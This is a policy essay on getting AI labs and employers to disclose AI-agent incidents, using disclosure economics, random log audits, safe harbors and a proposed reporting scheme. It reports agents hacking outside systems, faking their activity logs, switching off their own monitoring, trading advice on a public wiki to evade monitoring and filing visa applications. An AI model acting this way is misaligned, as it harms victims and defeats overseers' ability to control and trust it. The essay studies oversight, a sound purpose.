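The usual objection to bans is that they lead employees to hide their AI use. The Melbourne survey offers some support for this. Employees were most likely to have put company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools where the employer banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where it had a policy guiding use and 33% where it had no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG conclude that outright bans may be ineffective.

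We can't tell from these figures whether bans cause the behaviour. A firm may ban AI because it has caught staff uploading confidential files. Banks and law firms may hold more sensitive material and also write more rules. A ban could even halve the uploads and still leave a firm above average, if uploads were very high to begin with.

Bans do stop some people. Of the employees who never used AI at work, 14% (about 4% of all employees) said one reason was that their employer had not approved or allowed it. For a firm mainly concerned about a few very sensitive databases, deterring even some users may be worth it, even if the remaining users are less candid about their use.

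Much of the unfairness comes from slow approval. To address this, an employer could first review the applications of employees who asked permission before using an agent, then review the agents that others declared, holding both to the same security standard. Employees who broke the rule would escape punishment but gain no lasting advantage.

A firm can still punish recklessness, such as connecting an agent to payroll after the security team has refused, or deleting an agent's logs. These are worse than skipping a form. The firm should define recklessness by what the employee knew and did, not by how much damage followed, because otherwise the people with the most important things to report would be afraid to report them. By that standard, the Vercel employee who clicked "Allow All" might deserve retraining more than dismissal, despite the breach that followed.

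If a firm permanently promised not to punish employees who declare an agent within ten days of starting to use it, employees would in effect only have to notify the firm instead of getting its permission. That may be a better rule for agents that summarize public documents. But ten days is far too long for agents that can move money, so the firm would have to keep requiring approval before employees use them and accept that some employees will hide what they run.

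## How can a firm disclose without revealing what matters?

Anyone who receives a disclosure about AI agents must also judge what the firm left out. In one economic theory, firms leave out nothing important, because outsiders assume that anything left out is bad news.

### Silence as bad news

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can withhold any of them but can't lie, because the customer can check every claim. If the customer can also tell when the salesman is withholding something, they will assume the worst about it, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

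Suppose three AI labs had 1, 8 and 9 serious agent incidents last year. An insurer knows these totals but not which lab had which, and it charges each lab according to how many incidents it thinks that lab had. If all three stay silent, the insurer assumes each had the average of 6. The lab with 1 incident then opens its records to get a lower premium. The other two must have had 8.5 on average, so the lab with 8 can also lower its premium by disclosing. The insurer can now work out that the last lab had 9. Economists call this "unravelling".

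If real firms behaved this way, regulators would have little need for leniency, because insurers, customers and investors would penalize firms that stay silent without any help from the law.

### Why secrecy survives

Unravelling stops when outsiders don't know whether a firm has anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) used this idea to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business.

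Suppose there are 300 labs. A third had 1 incident, a third had 8 and a third had 9, and half the labs in each group have never searched their logs. Those 150 labs averaged 6 incidents each, but they have no total to disclose to the insurer. Of the labs that have searched, the 50 with 1 incident disclose it. If the other 100 stay silent, the insurer faces 250 silent labs with an average of 7 incidents, so a lab with 8 or 9 saves money by staying silent. The labs that never searched pay slightly too much, because the insurer can't distinguish them from labs that are hiding their totals.

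If 270 of the labs have searched their logs, the insurer expects more incidents from a silent lab, so the 90 labs with 8 incidents now disclose them. Only the 90 labs with 9 incidents and the 30 that haven't searched stay silent, and the insurer expects 8.25 incidents from each. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes this as a general feature of Dye's model, in which people disclose more of their evidence when they are more likely to have it. A law that only required labs to search their logs could therefore lead some to publish what they found.

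Firms can also exploit outsiders' uncertainty about how much evidence they have. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of an investment record. If buyers don't know when trading began, the seller can show a short, successful record and leave out earlier losses. A lab could similarly hand over its agents' logs from July on and imply that it kept none before then.

Disclosure costs, such as collateral liability, can also stop unravelling. In the three-lab example, suppose disclosing costs a lab as much as the premium on one extra incident. The lab with 8 incidents would in effect pay for 9 if it disclosed but only 8.5 if it stayed silent, so it stays silent.

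*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two explanations by letting the cost of disclosure vary in ways that outsiders can't see. It treats a firm with no information as one whose cost is infinite. The model fits data on companies' earnings forecasts, which include many negative surprises that the older models would rule out. If AI labs are similar, a silent lab may have had terrible incidents or just have cautious lawyers, and a lab that discloses something embarrassing may simply have a low disclosure cost.

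People also fail to assume the worst when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other players to react, and those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was often sensible.

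### Ways to disclose very little

One option between silence and full disclosure is a *token disclosure*, which is true but minor and earns the firm credit while the serious matter stays hidden. For example, a lab might report that a coding agent had installed an unapproved software library, but not that another agent had switched off its own monitoring. The many paperwork breaches that firms disclosed to the EPA look like token disclosures, although honest firms might have disclosed the same breaches.

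A firm can also bury a serious incident in trivia, for instance by sending the regulator a report every time its monitor blocks an agent's command. Suppose a firm files 2,000 reports, of which 5 are serious, and the regulator's staff have time to read 100 chosen at random. They have only a 23% chance of reading at least one serious report. If the regulator instead limits the number of reports, the firm chooses which ones to send. Milgrom found that when a customer can take in only a few facts, the salesman can be expected to report the most favourable ones.

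A flood of reports can arise without anyone intending it, since even honest firms had good reason to over-report to the SEC during its municipal bond initiative. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) describes how reports linked to generative AI at an American hotline for child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. Many of them did not establish what part AI had played.

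Firms can also wait to disclose until discovery is near. According to ABC News, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May 2026, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal that one of its agents had infiltrated a government health statistics portal in June. Neither delay proves that the company hoped to avoid disclosure, since establishing what an agent did can take months. But more than half of leniency applications in European cartel cases came after an investigation opened, so waiting is common when firms have something to lose.

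A firm can also choose a narrow definition. An employer might count only the agents its IT department bought, and a lab might count only successful break-ins. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, and said it had found no evidence of a compromise. On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Both accounts can be true, because a failed attack compromises nothing. OpenAI may not have known about the attempt, but someone who read only its account would not have learned of it.

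A disclosure rule's definitions matter most for early warnings. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach. A rule that covered only harm to other companies could have excluded many of them.

Finally, a firm can disclose that an agent exists without describing its permissions or behaviour. A register might list "AI document assistant, 40 users" for an application that can read and send email from every user's account. The entry is accurate, but an inspector choosing which of 500 agents to examine would probably skip it.

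### What AI vendors told public buyers

Companies that sell AI to American local governments also tend to describe what a system is for and say little about how well it works. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, has a vendor form called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions. More than 300 public organizations use it.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored each FactSheet on several topics from 1 (minimal information) to 3 (substantive information). The scores measure how much the vendors disclosed, not whether it was true.

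Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on the system's purpose and limits, but only 7 did on training data, where 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Many vendors left the question about their approach to responsible AI blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

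Vendors also chose flattering measures. One answered the question about performance by reporting a 70–90% cut in report-writing time. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show how many errors the reports contained.

The interviews help explain these gaps. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so many vendors treated the form as an advertisement. They also worried that competitors could use public records requests to obtain anything they told a government. One vendor said of its methods, "that's our edge". Other vendors had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data it was trained on. The coalition could do little to correct the gaps, because its review mainly checked whether vendors had answered every question.

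These vendors were trying to win customers, and they faced no fine for leaving something out. Confidential reports to a regulator that can punish omissions might be more informative. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that mandatory schemes with open-ended questions would have many of the same problems, but they did not test this. Their findings apply most directly to voluntary public registers of AI agents, where firms would have a similar motive to advertise.

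### How can a regulator get fuller disclosures?

#### Matching credit to the violation

Token disclosure benefits a firm most when the regulator rewards general cooperation. Suppose a firm is hiding an agent that would bring a $10 million penalty if detected, and the chance of detection is 20%. If reporting a trivial breach halves the penalty for anything the regulator finds later, it lowers the expected penalty for the hidden agent from $2 million to $1 million. A regulator can remove this reward by waiving only the penalty for the violation that the firm reports.

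If the regulator gave larger discounts for more serious disclosures, it would have to judge severity early, often from the firm's own account, and firms might exaggerate minor incidents. Generous discounts for the worst violations would also weaken deterrence where it matters most.

#### A signed statement of completeness

Milgrom's result depends on the customer being able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". Signing the claim doesn't let the customer verify it, but it turns an omission into a false statement that the regulator can punish. The University of Queensland experiment suggests that some people who would stay silent would not tell an explicit lie.

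The statement should also specify which networks and logs the firm searched, what dates the search covered, and whether the firm asked employees about agents on personal accounts. In Dye's model, firms can withhold what they found because outsiders are unsure whether they looked. Describing the search removes much of that doubt.

An executive at a company with thousands of AI agents can't honestly certify that a list of them is complete. Lawyers may add "to the best of our knowledge", which gives the executive a reason to know as little as possible. It is easier to certify honestly that the company carried out a specified search, and that claim is easier to check.

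#### Random checks of logs

A regulator or outside auditor could read a random sample of the records that a lab's agents leave behind. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* gives theoretical support for this idea. In its model, investors sometimes find out whether a firm has received information, and the more likely they are to find out, the less the firm withholds.

Random checks work much better against repeated behaviour than against a single event. Suppose a lab's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year:

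| Tasks that involved a serious incident | Chance of finding at least one in a 1% sample | Chance in a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99% |

If each record takes 15 minutes to read, the smaller sample of 1,000 records takes 250 hours and the larger sample of 10,000 takes 2,500. Auditors could save time by sampling more heavily from agents that can reach the internet or change training data. They would also need access to trade secrets and customer data, and the ability to recognize an incident. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their activity logs, so auditors would need to compare an agent's logs with records that the agent could not edit.

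#### Withdrawing protection after a serious omission

Suppose a firm has reported several violations and received waivers worth $5 million, but has hidden another agent. If the regulator would cancel the waivers on finding that agent, and the chance of finding it is 20%, hiding it costs the firm an extra $1 million on average. This threat is weaker for a firm that made only a token disclosure, because it has little protection to lose, so the regulator would also need a separate fine for false statements.

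#### Standard templates

The FactSheet was a standard template, which makes reports easier to compare, but its weakness was that vendors could answer however they liked. For an AI agent, "Describe the system's access" can be answered vaguely, while "Can it send email outside the company without a person's approval?" requires a yes or no. A question about incidents should define "incident" and ask how many tasks the agent completed, since three incidents in a hundred tasks are more worrying than three in a million.

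Kuehnert and colleagues point to New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which specifies how auditors must measure bias, and suggest that researchers compare it with looser rules. Precise questions can miss new kinds of behaviour. Few people writing a disclosure template in 2025 would have thought to ask whether agents were leaving messages for each other on a German wiki. An open question at the end would help, as long as firms still had to answer the fixed questions.

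#### A cut-off once an investigation begins

Ending leniency once an investigation begins discourages firms from waiting to report, but it gives a firm under investigation no reason to volunteer more. A smaller discount on the penalty at that stage can provide one. If an investigation raises the chance of detection from 20% to 80%, a 25% discount is enough to make reporting worthwhile, ignoring collateral liability.

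The cut-off also needs a clear date. If it depends on a secret investigation, a firm can't know whether it still qualifies. A journalist's call would be easy to date, but the firm might then spend its time preparing a public statement instead of informing the regulator. Whatever cut-off the regulator chooses, firms should still have to warn victims, who may need to change their passwords that day.

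### Do strict conditions deter honest firms?

A rule that punishes omissions may deter honest firms from reporting, because they can leave things out by mistake. Suppose a firm's known violations carry penalties of $5 million, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find them. Staying silent then costs the firm $1 million on average. The regulator offers a full waiver for reporting but will cancel it if it later finds a serious omission. If the firm thinks the chance of cancellation is 10%, it reports, because reporting costs $500,000 on average. At 30%, that rises to $1.5 million, so the firm stays silent.

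With a full waiver and no collateral liability, the firm reports only if it is less likely to lose the waiver than to be caught after staying silent. This is a serious problem for AI, because the chance of detection may be low and even a careful firm can overlook an agent. The regulator could limit cancellation to omissions that the firm knew about or would have found through the search it promised. This protects honest firms, but the regulator then has to prove that the firm knew about the omission or skipped part of the search.

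A regulator could also accept a short initial report within days and ask for a statement of completeness two months later. The firm could then send an urgent warning before its lawyers had checked everything else.

There is some evidence that a forgiving approach produces more candid answers. One public official told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor had answered openly because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions weren't a trap. But this is one account, and a regulator investigating a violation can't offer the same reassurance as a friendly customer.

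#### Are minor reports still worth having?

A minor report can be useful if someone compares it with others. Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations in tests connected with the testing company Irregular. Irregular said that Meta's case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Several such reports point to a shared cause that other labs can check for, while one alone might look like an isolated mistake. A regulator should therefore accept minor reports without treating them as proof of good conduct.

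Reporting small problems might also build a habit of reporting larger ones. In a related study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used 1993–2003 data on US factories covered by the Clean Air Act to study when firms keep their promises to police themselves.

Firms were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when they and their competitors were under close surveillance. They were less likely to do so if they had made those promises under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement, though other differences between the firms may explain some of the pattern.

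Applied to AI labs, these findings support routine checks on every large developer over promises extracted from one lab during a scandal. They also suggest that honest reporting will become a habit mostly in labs that already comply fairly well.

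## What should AI companies be offered for coming forward?

In autumn 2026, the US government warned AI companies not to hide incidents, then began to offer them protection for reporting them. It has not decided what the protection will be, or whether it will cover a company whose own agent caused the harm.

### The federal demand and the federal offer

On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose and remedy such incidents. The task force called this a national security obligation (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*) but named no penalty for companies that ignored it. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

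On November 12 the task force turned to incentives. An unnamed official said it had asked agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The argument was that the old standards for taking action over a cybersecurity incident might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information. The report calls this a reversal, because the Federal Trade Commission had recently hinted at legal action against AI companies over unsafe products.

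Accounts of the meeting differ on whom the relief would protect. A Reuters story based on an administration statement, carried as The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), described legal relief for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that report weaknesses and attacks. It mentioned only reporting standards for AI developers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a think tank's newsletter, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks that report voluntarily and in good faith. But 金融界 wrote that the offer was for AI companies, and Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, wrote that it covered AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

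A regulator gives up little by forgiving Hugging Face's security lapses in return for a prompt report, because Hugging Face did not cause the attack on its servers. Forgiving OpenAI for the same attack would mean giving up a penalty on the company whose agents carried it out.

A presidential memo dated December 7 directs federal agencies to spend 12 months encouraging voluntary reports, including of incidents that companies aren't legally required to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). Agencies are to review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create, but companies must still fix the weaknesses they report. The relief is for individuals and companies that find a weakness or an incident and report it to help with repair and prevention, according to a Korean article (정, 2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*).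 This could include a lab that reports its own agent, but the agencies will have to decide.

The memo instructs federal agencies, so it can't stop California from fining a lab under SB 53, the European Commission from fining one under the EU AI Act, or a victim from suing. It also leaves labs uncertain for up to a year. The European cartel reform of 2002 suggests that firms respond better to a guarantee than to a vague promise.

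Announcing future relief can even delay reports. Suppose a lab faces a $10 million penalty, a 20% chance of detection and $3 million in collateral liability. It expects that in six months a rule will waive the penalty for labs that report and cut their collateral liability to $1 million. If the chance of detection before then is 5%, waiting costs the lab $1.6 million on average, while reporting now would cost at least $3 million. The agencies could remove this reason to wait by promising that any relief will also cover reports filed since December 7.

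### Protections already in law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main federal protection for sharing information about cyberattacks, was about to expire when the memo appeared. It lets companies exchange technical details of threats with each other and with the government, and protects them from liability for doing so. Stan writes that these protections lapsed in January, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) cites a law approved on September 2 that set them to expire on December 11, 2026. Reuters and 정 also put the expiry in December.

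Even if Congress renews the act, it will do little to protect a lab whose agent has attacked someone. The act covers the sharing of threat information and some monitoring of networks. A lab could safely tell other companies which internet addresses its agents had attacked from, but the victims could still sue over the attack itself.

Texas offers something closer to audit immunity. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids certain uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging self-harm or unlawful discrimination. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through outside feedback or its own testing. It is also not liable for one that it finds through an internal review if it substantially follows a recognized risk-management framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's.

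The Texas defence rewards a company for looking for problems, which audit privilege alone may not do. But it doesn't require the company to tell anyone what it found, so the state may learn nothing unless it sues. Because most of the law's prohibitions depend on intent, a lab whose agent escapes from a test would rarely need the defence.

### A safe harbor for the people who look

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a safe harbor for outside auditors and safety researchers rather than for the labs. They worry that auditors, which usually have far less money than labs, may refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. For example, a lab might sue if its share price fell after a critical audit. Independent researchers may fear that a lab will suspend their accounts for testing its models.

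The proposal has four parts:

- It covers testing done in good faith under rules that the parties have disclosed, as in cybersecurity, where many companies publish terms for people who look for flaws.
- The tester must disclose findings responsibly, must not take or misuse sensitive information, and must not do anything that would be illegal for other reasons.
- It protects the tester both from lawsuits and from losing access to the model.
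- It is not a blanket immunity. The tester has to show that they met the conditions, and a court or other body may decide this after a dispute has begun.

Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a "liability gap". Suppose an auditor approves a lab's monitoring, and an agent then evades it and gets into a hospital's records. If the law protects the auditor and the lab can use the audit as a defense, the hospital has nobody to sue.

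The last part of the proposal will discourage some researchers, because they can't be sure in advance that they qualify. Without waiting for a legislature, a lab can reduce that uncertainty by publishing what it permits and promising not to retaliate. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary framework of this kind in January (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). But none of the ten state bills on advanced AI in Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) contained a safe harbor for AI-assisted security research.

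Protecting auditors can make leniency for labs more effective. In the running example, a full waiver doesn't make reporting worthwhile when the chance of detection is 20%. If better-protected auditors raised the chance to 25%, hiding would cost the lab $3.25 million on average. The regulator could charge the lab up to $250,000 for reporting, and the lab would still do better to report.

Brundage and colleagues are much more cautious about shielding the labs themselves. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a customer knowingly misuses a model in a way even the best precautions could not have prevented. An agent that escapes from a lab's own test is almost the opposite case, because there is no customer and the lab controls the precautions. They warn that giving labs a broad shield in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

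### Would labs report without compulsion?

Supporters of voluntary reporting can point out that legal definitions keep leaving out important events. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach even though California's law did not cover it, and Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms before the task force made its demand. A protected voluntary channel lets companies report strange behaviour that lawmakers didn't anticipate, without lawyers first having to decide whether an event meets a threshold. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if the government and others work with the industry.

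The argument for requiring disclosure starts from the same incidents. Reuters notes that labs often disclosed them weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the firms themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

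That last point is weaker than it looks, because reports under these laws are mostly confidential. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Commission, so a company can meet a legal duty to inform a regulator without informing the public. GovAI also objects that investigations of the 2026 incidents were limited and voluntary, and left important questions open. Confidential reporting doesn't resolve that objection, and the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

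A company's two-page report may not explain why its agent misbehaved, because even an honest company may not know the cause, and one that does know may leave it out. An investigator with the power to demand logs and question staff can find out. GovAI therefore asks whether a reporting system gets incidents investigated and used to improve safety across the industry, as well as whether it gets them reported. LawAI's proposed duty to detect incidents would also help, because nobody can investigate an incident the company never noticed.

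Some members of Congress would require more than reporting. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access to models with a mandatory National Security Agency review, backed by penalties.

The running example shows why protection and compulsion may each depend on the other. The table assumes a 20% chance of detection, $3 million in collateral liability for a lab caught hiding an incident, and a regulator that waives the whole penalty for a lab that reports.

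| Penalty for a lab caught hiding an incident | Average cost of hiding | Cost of reporting with no liability relief | Cost of reporting if relief cuts liability to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| $10 million | $2.6 million | $3 million | $1 million |

A lab is better off reporting only in the bottom right corner, where it gets liability relief for reporting and faces a penalty for silence. With relief alone, a lab has too little to fear from hiding, and a penalty alone leaves in place the liability that deters it from reporting. The federal offer is close to the top row because the task force has named no penalty for labs that stay silent, although the FTC's hints may worry some of them.

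A voluntary system could still work if concealment greatly increased the damage to a lab's reputation. If being caught hiding an incident cost a lab $6 million in lawsuits and lost customers instead of $3 million, hiding would cost $1.2 million on average. A lab that could report for $1 million would then do so even without a fine. Nobody has measured these amounts. The two sides disagree partly about whether discovery is likely and embarrassing enough to deter concealment without a penalty. It probably is for an agent that leaves thousands of messages on a public website, but probably not for one that switches off its own monitoring inside the lab.

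Combining compulsory and voluntary reporting has some precedent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, favoured compulsory reports from AI developers, voluntary reports from users, and a safe harbor for outside evaluators. American aviation similarly combines confidential reports from pilots with official investigations of crashes.

### Who bears the $2 million?

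Cutting a reporting lab's liability from $3 million to $1 million makes reporting worthwhile at any reduced fine below $1.6 million, as the earlier formula showed. If the whole $3 million is compensation for people the agent harmed, someone still has to bear the other $2 million. The victims bear it if a legislature caps their claims, and taxpayers do if a public fund compensates the victims. A levy on all large labs would spread the cost across the industry, including labs whose agents behaved well. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays for such harm even without a safe harbor.

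Some collateral liability does not compensate victims. If part of the $2 million would have gone to legal fees, a simple claims process could save that money without hurting anyone. Punitive damages are an intermediate case, because victims receive the money but it does not make up for a loss.

Victims may be better off on average under a cap. In the example, only 20% of victims learn what happened when labs hide incidents, so compensation averages $600,000 across all victims. If every lab reports and pays each victim $1 million, the average rises by $400,000. But victims who would have discovered the attack themselves receive $2 million less each. Hugging Face, for example, had already found the intruder and would have gained nothing from a cap on its claim.

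The reduced fine can cover most of the victims' shortfall. If the regulator charges a reporting lab $1.5 million and gives them the money, the victims receive $2.5 million of their $3 million, and a fund has to cover only the remaining $500,000. The lab pays $2.5 million in total, compared with the $2.6 million that hiding would cost on average. It therefore has almost as much incentive as before to prevent the incident, though a full waiver would weaken that incentive.

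One full $10 million penalty from a lab caught hiding an incident would cover that last $500,000 in twenty cases. If nearly every lab reported, there would be few such penalties, and taxpayers or an industry levy would have to make up the difference.

### A combined scheme

A legislature could combine a duty to report with protection for companies that report. The figures below come from the running example, and a real scheme would need better estimates of the chance of detection and the harm.

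#### Who qualifies

The scheme should cover any organization that runs agents that can act on outsiders' systems or change other AI models, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the agents. Matias and Zhang cite June 2026 work at the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A law limited to the biggest labs would not cover a smaller company that lost control of such an agent.

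An organization would lose its protection if it had told the agent to take the harmful action or had deleted the agent's logs. A lab with a previous incident would still qualify if it improved its containment.

#### What to declare

Companies would have to report when an agent enters someone else's system without permission, gets around its developer's controls or evades monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The visa forms would need a separate clause covering agents that submit false or unauthorized material to a real organization, because opening a public form doesn't require permission.

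Reporting near misses would be voluntary, and the reports would be fully protected. For example, if a monitor stops an agent from uploading customer files, the lab could describe the attempt without risking a fine.

Each compulsory report should state what the agent could access, when it began running, which outside systems it interacted with and whether the logs still exist. Every few months, organizations with nothing to report would have to sign a statement saying so.

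#### Whom to tell, and when

A single federal office should receive the reports and pass them to the relevant state authorities and agencies. Newsroom America notes that the task force itself has called for clearer and less duplicative reporting. Any protection a lab receives for reporting must apply wherever the report is sent. If a lab earns a waiver from the federal office and California then fines it using the same document, the next lab won't report. Congress could prevent this, but it can't bind the European Commission, so labs that operate in Europe would still have some liability.

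A lab should warn victims as soon as it can identify them, and send the office a short report within 72 hours, the deadline New York has chosen. It would then have another 60 days to complete its search and sign a statement describing the search. The 72 hours would start when any employee learns of a fact listed in the law, such as an agent's entry into an outside system. EPA's Audit Policy also starts its deadline when any employee knows.

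#### What the regulator waives

If a company reported an incident promptly, the regulator would reduce the $10 million penalty to $1.5 million, or to nothing if it harmed nobody. The regulator would also bar punitive damages and keep plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, though they could still use the logs.

A lab that waits until an investigation has begun should be offered much less. If the chance of detection has risen to 80%, hiding costs $10.4 million on average. With collateral liability of $1 million, the lab would still gain by reporting if the fine were below $9.4 million. If the law withdrew the liability relief at that stage, the fine would have to be below $7.4 million.

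Under the safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues propose, an outside researcher who finds an escaped agent would normally tell the lab before telling the public. The lab could then quickly report the agent to the regulator and claim to have come forward on its own. To prevent this, the larger discount should end when the lab receives the researcher's warning, and the lab should have to say whether it has received one.

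#### What nobody waives

Victims would still be entitled to full compensation for their actual losses, with the fund paying part of it. The lab should directly pay a share of the loss, a third in this example, because a fixed limit of $1 million would give it no financial reason to prevent a $50 million disaster. The lab would also have to repair the damage and notify people whose personal data had leaked, and it would still face the usual penalties for deliberate crimes and false statements.

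#### How to check completeness

The regulator would read random samples of logs and compare them with what the lab declared. Brundage and colleagues suggest two further checks. Rewards for whistleblowers would give staff a reason to reveal what their lab left out of its report. An account of how the lab used its computing power could expose a training run or a group of agents that it didn't report.

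None of this would rule out deception by a determined company. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and write that the two highest are not yet feasible. Auditors could exclude significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Until that level is feasible, the scheme depends on making omissions risky for companies.

#### What silence costs

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small for this scheme. With a 20% chance of detection, hiding an incident would cost a lab $800,000 on average, while reporting it would cost $1 million even with a full waiver and liability relief. The maximum would have to exceed $2 million for a full waiver to make reporting cost less than hiding, and $9.5 million for the regulator to also charge the $1.5 million that helps compensate victims. The $10 million maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 would have been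 just enough.

Governments can also use their purchasing power. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies require audits before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. A government could similarly refuse new contracts for a year to a lab that hid a reportable incident. This would hurt some labs more than the fine, but it wouldn't affect a lab that doesn't sell to governments.

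### The wiki under the scheme

Anyone could edit DseWiki, so the posts by OpenAI's agents might not have been reportable on their own. But if the agents had used the advice they exchanged there to evade OpenAI's monitoring, the company would have had 72 hours to report it after an employee found out. Officials reportedly knew weeks before the researchers went public, so the moderator would probably have learned in August who was writing the pages.

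The deadline would not have helped in June, when the moderator was already deleting pages and OpenAI may not have known about the pages. OpenAI would have had to search its agents' outgoing traffic to give an earlier warning, so the scheme would need to specify how often a lab must search.
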